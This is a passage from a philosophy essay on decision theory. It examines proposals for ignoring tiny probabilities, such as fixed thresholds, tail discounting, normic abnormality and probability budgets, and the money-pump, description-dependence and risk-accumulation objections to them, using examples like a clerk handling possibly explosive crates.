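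Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that people who maximise expected utility in such cases will very probably end up needlessly poor and close to death. He would treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Nicholas Smith defends a similar view in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, though he thinks an agent may do this but doesn't have to. According to Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, the Comte de Buffon set the threshold for ignoring a probability at 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man dies within a day. Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, because he is willing to ignore the chance of fifty tails in a row.

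At Monton's threshold, the clerk has to consider explosives, and a man hurrying to return a DVD has to consider muggers. So a threshold low enough to be safe is little help to people who exclude worlds to save time. A threshold of 1 in 1,000 makes the arithmetic easier, but the problems below arise at any threshold, given enough tickets or repetitions. Some agents don't need a threshold. If there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be, and the limit isn't too extreme, the stranger can't keep raising the stakes. Kosonen points out that the standard axioms of expected utility theory already require such limits.

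A threshold also produces strange preferences. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, an agent prefers a 1.01-in-1,000 chance of $1 to a 0.99-in-1,000 chance of $1 billion. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call such views "timid" and fanatical views "reckless". They argue that every theory must be timid, be reckless or violate transitivity, the principle that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C.

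An agent with a guaranteed gain could be offered a series of exchanges, each of which cuts the probability of winning by 1 per cent and makes the prize a million times better. Each exchange looks like an improvement, but after 688 of them the chance of winning is below 1 in 1,000, and more exchanges can make it as low as we like. If every exchange is an improvement and preferences are transitive, the tiny chance at the end is better than the guaranteed gain at the start. An agent with a threshold has to refuse one of the exchanges.

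### What "incoherent" means

An agent's preference for the chance of a dollar over a slightly smaller chance of a billion need not conflict with her other preferences, though it is odd. Her choices conflict if she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, or if together they leave her worse off in every world than other choices open to her would. Wlodek Rabinowicz describes the usual test for such conflicts, which is whether a clever bookmaker who knows no more than the agent could get her to act to her own guaranteed disadvantage.

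An agent can also choose an option that is worse by her own credences. Suppose the clerk keeps a credence of 0.001 in explosives but ignores them and uses the lift. She accepts an expected utility of −90.01 when she could have had 8. This is a serious mistake, but no bookmaker could count on profiting from it, since she will almost certainly end up with 2 more units of utility than the other option would have given her.

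"Incoherent" should describe only conflicts between choices. If it also covered every choice with a lower expected utility than some alternative, it would mean little more than "mistaken". The clerk's choice may still seem to conflict with her credence, even if it doesn't conflict with her other choices. It does if a credence is just a disposition to choose, but then she doesn't really have a credence of 0.001. If a credence is something more, as Ross and Schroeder think, she can have one and fail to act on it. It is then clearer to say that she is acting against her own estimate of the risk than to call her incoherent.

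### How the agent describes the possibilities

If exactly one of 10,000 equally likely lottery tickets will win, an agent with a threshold of 1 in 1,000 ignores the possibility that any given ticket wins, although one of them has to. She then has no possibilities left to spread her credence over, and rescaling would mean dividing zero by zero. Pruss (2022) describes a game that pays K dollars, where K is a random whole number from −1 to some large N. If N is 9,998, there are 10,000 equally likely outcomes. The player can lose at most a dollar and wins $4,998.50 on average, but the rule gives the agent no reason to play.

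Even when some possibilities are left, the agent's choice can depend on how she describes them. In Martin Smith's example, someone wants to drill into a wall to hang a painting. One in 10,000 similar houses has asbestos in its walls, and half of those have blue asbestos and half brown. If he ignores any chance below 1 in 15,000, he ignores the 1-in-20,000 chance of releasing blue dust and the equal chance of releasing brown dust, and starts drilling. But if he thinks of both as "asbestos dust", the chance is 1 in 10,000 and he has to count it. The two kinds are equally harmful, so the colour shouldn't affect his choice.

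One response is to ignore only some kinds of small probability. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes low objective chances from low credences that reflect uncertainty about what the world is like. Someone who rounded only the second kind down to zero could ignore the stranger's threat without ignoring lottery tickets. But she could still divide the threat into many versions, each less likely than the whole, so her choice would still depend on how she described the threat.

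Another response is to settle on one description in advance. The most detailed description won't do, because if the man distinguishes every possible mixture of dust, all the outcomes fall below the threshold. Kosonen considers treating two outcomes as different only if the agent prefers one to the other. This puts blue and brown asbestos together, but it leads to trouble elsewhere. Suppose a machine picks a number from 1 to 100, and the agent ignores any prize with a probability below 0.03:

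| Number | Gamble A | Gamble B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 49 | $10 | $10 |
| 50 | $10 | $100 |
| 51 | $100 | $100 |
| 52 to 100 | $0 | $0 |

B is better than A if the number is 50, and otherwise the two are the same. But the agent ignores the $100 prizes, so she values A at 0.50 / 0.99 × $10, or about $5.05, and B at 0.49 / 0.98 × $10, or $5. She chooses A because she ignores the number 50 when she evaluates B but not when she evaluates A.

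Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson give a simpler example, with two acts that pay the same except in a state below the threshold, where one pays 1 and the other −1. An agent who ignores that state is indifferent between them, much as she would be about the bet that can only lose. Martin Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* replies that she could accept this indifference or break ties by counting every state. Breaking ties handles their example but not Kosonen's, because $5.05 and $5 are not tied. To avoid Kosonen's problem as well, the agent has to ignore the same states for every act, as she does in Smith's version.

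She also has to ignore the same states in every comparison. Kosonen shows what happens if she doesn't. The machine again picks a number from 1 to 100, but now the agent ignores any state with a probability below 0.02:

- A pays $1,000 for 1 or 2 and otherwise nothing.
- B always pays $10.
- C pays $1,000 for 1 and otherwise $1.

When she compares A with B, the numbers 1 and 2 form a single state with probability 0.02, so she counts it and prefers A, by $20 to $10. When she compares B with C, only the number 1 is a separate state, so she ignores it and prefers B, by $10 to $1. When she compares C with A, 1 and 2 are separate states because C pays differently for them, so she ignores both and prefers C, by $1 to nothing. Whichever gamble she picks, she prefers another.

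If she divides the numbers only once, her preferences no longer form a circle. If she groups 1 and 2 together, she ignores nothing, and gambles A, B and C are worth $20, $10 and $10.99. If she puts 1 on its own and groups the rest together, she ignores 1, and they are worth about $10.10, $10 and $1. The two divisions rank B and C differently, but each ranking is consistent, because an agent who excludes the same worlds from every option is maximising expected utility with rescaled credences.

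Full belief works this way. While the clerk is certain that the crate is safe, she leaves the explosive worlds out of every option, so excluding them can't make her choices go round in a circle. Excluding worlds for only one decision at a time is riskier. If the clerk draws a new table for each pair of options and includes different worlds in each table, her choices can go round in a circle, like those of the agent with three gambles.

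### Risks that add up

Excluded risks still accumulate when the description is fixed. Suppose the clerk handles 1,000 crates, each with an independent 0.001 chance of holding explosives, and ignores that possibility every time. The chance that no crate holds explosives is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37, so there is about a 63 per cent chance that something she excluded happens.

The same thing can happen when one act affects many people. Kosonen imagines someone firing a gun into the air at a celebration. Everyone enjoys a few seconds of excitement, and each person's chance of being hit is negligible, but somebody will probably be hit. Similarly, if a single contaminated dose is given at random to one of 10,000 people, each person's risk is 1 in 10,000, but someone is certain to receive it. *Against the De Minimis Principle* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2020) argues that a threshold either requires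 people to ignore risks they shouldn't ignore, even someone's certain death, or is of no use to agents with limited time and information.

Full belief has this problem too. At a boldness of 0.1, Levi's clerk rejected an answer if her credence in it was below 0.05. If she asks about each crate separately, she becomes certain that each is safe, and so that all 1,000 are. If she asks instead whether any of the 1,000 holds explosives, her credence is 0.63 for yes and 0.37 for no, so she rejects neither answer and suspends judgement. Her choices fit together either way, because she acts on a single set of full beliefs. But if she asks about the crates one at a time, she rules out that any of them holds explosives, which she originally considered more likely than not.

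Kosonen reports that Monton and Nicholas Smith reply that an agent should evaluate similar choices together. The clerk would then ask whether to use the lift for all 1,000 crates. The chance of at least one explosion is well above the threshold, so she would count it and carry the crates. This is good advice, but it makes each choice depend on how many others she groups with it. If the risk per crate is 1 in 100,000, she may ignore the risk for 100 crates, where the total is just below 1 in 1,000, but not for 101. Kosonen suggests that a defender could call the threshold vague, which would make the change less abrupt but would not remove it.

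A budget for the total excluded probability directly limits accumulation. With a budget of 0.001 for all 1,000 crates, the clerk can exclude explosives from only one of them. She can no longer exclude every ticket in a lottery, since ten tickets use up the budget. Pruss objects that a budget doesn't determine which possibilities to drop. In his game, it hardly matters whether the player drops the ten worst outcomes or the ten best, because the average of the rest changes by only about $10. But if the top prize were $1 billion, dropping that outcome alone would lower the value of the game by about $100,000. To keep to a budget, the clerk also has to add up the probabilities of everything she ignores, which is hard to do in a hurry.

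Under tail discounting, a version that Beckstead and Thomas discuss, the agent orders an act's outcomes from worst to best, cuts the same amount of probability from each end, and rescales the rest. In the asbestos example, the outcomes with asbestos dust are the worst and have a total probability of 1 in 10,000. If the man cuts 1 in 15,000 from each end, he still has to count the remaining 1 in 30,000, whatever colours he distinguishes. Kosonen finds that this method, with ties broken by full expected utility, avoids the mistake about the two gambles that paid $10 and $100. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise method, including this one, leads either to fanatical verdicts or to circular preferences, and that letting the threshold vary with context doesn't help.

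Martin Smith prefers a threshold for abnormality, measured by how much special explanation an outcome would need. His measure follows the same rules as Spohn's ranks, so "blue or brown asbestos" is as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two, and dividing the possibility makes no difference. In a fair lottery, a win by any ticket would need no special explanation, so the agent can't ignore any of them. He thinks this explains why someone may ignore the risk of killing a person on a drive to the pharmacy, but not the risk of an innocent person's death in a lottery with one marked ticket, even if the lottery risk is smaller.

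Smith's proposal solves the problem of description better than the problem of accumulation. "At least one of these 1,000 crates holds explosives" is no more abnormal than "this crate holds explosives". If the clerk may ignore the claim about a single crate, she may also ignore the claim about the 1,000, even though its probability is 63 per cent. Smith only permits her to ignore it, so she could still count it. In *Privileged Worlds, Additivity and Maximal Risk* (2026), he responds to critics who object that risks add up, and argues that a different interpretation of his theory partly avoids the objection.

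### Paying to avoid one's own later choice

Kosonen shows that even the better threshold rules, including tail discounting, violate independence, an axiom of expected utility theory. Independence requires that if you prefer A to B, you also prefer some chance of A to the same chance of B, provided you get the same thing otherwise.

Suppose the agent ignores any loss with a probability below 0.02. She would rather have nothing than a coin toss that wins her $1 or loses her $1 million. Now suppose she faces the toss only if an event with probability 0.02 happens, and otherwise wins $1. Her chance of losing the million is 0.01, so she ignores it. On one of Kosonen's versions of the rule, her 0.99 chance of a dollar makes this gamble worth 99 cents to her. If she got nothing instead of the toss, her chance of a dollar would be 0.98, worth 98 cents. So she prefers the gamble with the toss, although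 she would turn down the toss by itself.

This lets someone else take her money:

1. She starts with the gamble that includes the toss. She knows that if the unlikely event happens, she will be able to swap the toss for nothing.
2. She foresees that she would make the swap, because by then her chance of losing the million would be one half. If she does nothing now, she therefore has a gamble worth 98 cents.
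3. For half a cent, someone offers to cancel the later swap. She pays, because the gamble with the toss is worth about 98.5 cents to her even after the fee.

She now has the gamble she started with, minus half a cent. She could have kept both the gamble and the half cent by turning down both offers. Her choices conflict because she ignores the loss at one moment and expects to count it at the next. In *Probability discounting and money pumps*, Kosonen (2024) concludes that this conflict undermines the case for ignoring small probabilities.

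The agent could avoid paying by choosing a plan for the whole series and sticking to it. But if she ignores the loss when she chooses the plan, she will plan to keep the toss. If the unlikely event happens, she will then risk $1 million on a fair coin for the sake of a dollar. Kosonen rejects this solution, and Johan Gustafsson argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that sticking to plans has its own problems. The solution works better if the agent counts the loss when she chooses the plan. She will then plan to make the swap and see no reason to pay anyone to cancel it.

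Someone who fully believed from the start that she would not lose the million would also keep her half cent. She would regard the toss as certain to pay a dollar both before and after the unlikely event, so she would have no later swap to guard against. Her choices would fit together, even though she could lose the million.

### An inspection worth nothing

Excluding a world can also make an agent refuse information. Suppose someone offers the clerk an inspection of her crate that is never wrong. By her original credences, her best option without the inspection is to carry the crate, for 8. With it, she can use the lift for 10 if the crate is safe and carry it for 8 if it isn't. Her expected value is then 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 8 = 9.998, so the inspection is worth 1.998 to her. Once she excludes the explosive world, she expects 10 with or without the inspection. It is then worth nothing to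 her, just as checking the serial number was when she was already certain that it wasn't prime, so she never looks for the evidence that would correct her.

The mistake can spread to other decisions. Barrington (2022) points out in *Deontological decision theory* that excluding a state changes the value of every act it is relevant to, and that the agent will refuse any bet on it. Suppose an insurer offers the clerk a policy that has a premium of 1 and pays 100,000 if the crate holds explosives. By her original credences the policy is worth 99 more than it costs, but she turns it down.

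If the clerk fully believes that the crate is safe, she can consistently use the lift, decline the inspection and refuse the insurance, since she does all three for the same reason. By the credences she had before she formed the belief, using the lift without an inspection is worth much less than inspecting first (about 100 less). But she no longer has those credences, so they can't be used to show that her present choices conflict. Her refusal to inspect is a good objection to forming the belief so readily, but it doesn't make her incoherent.

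A clerk who excludes explosives for only one decision at a time can make choices that are in real conflict. Suppose she counts explosives when she decides whether to pay for an inspection, but knows she will ignore them when she chooses between using the lift and carrying the crate by hand. Without an inspection, she expects to use the lift, which she now values at −90.01. The inspection is therefore worth about 100 to her, and she will pay 50 for it. She ends up with −40 if the crate is safe and −42 if it isn't. If she had skipped the inspection and carried the crate, she would have had 8 either way.

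She can remove this conflict by making both choices in a single plan. If she leaves explosives out of the whole plan, she uses the lift without an inspection. This is consistent, but given her own credence of 0.001 in explosives, its expected value is about 98 lower than that of carrying the crate. If she includes explosives throughout, she buys the inspection at any price below 1.998 and otherwise carries the crate.
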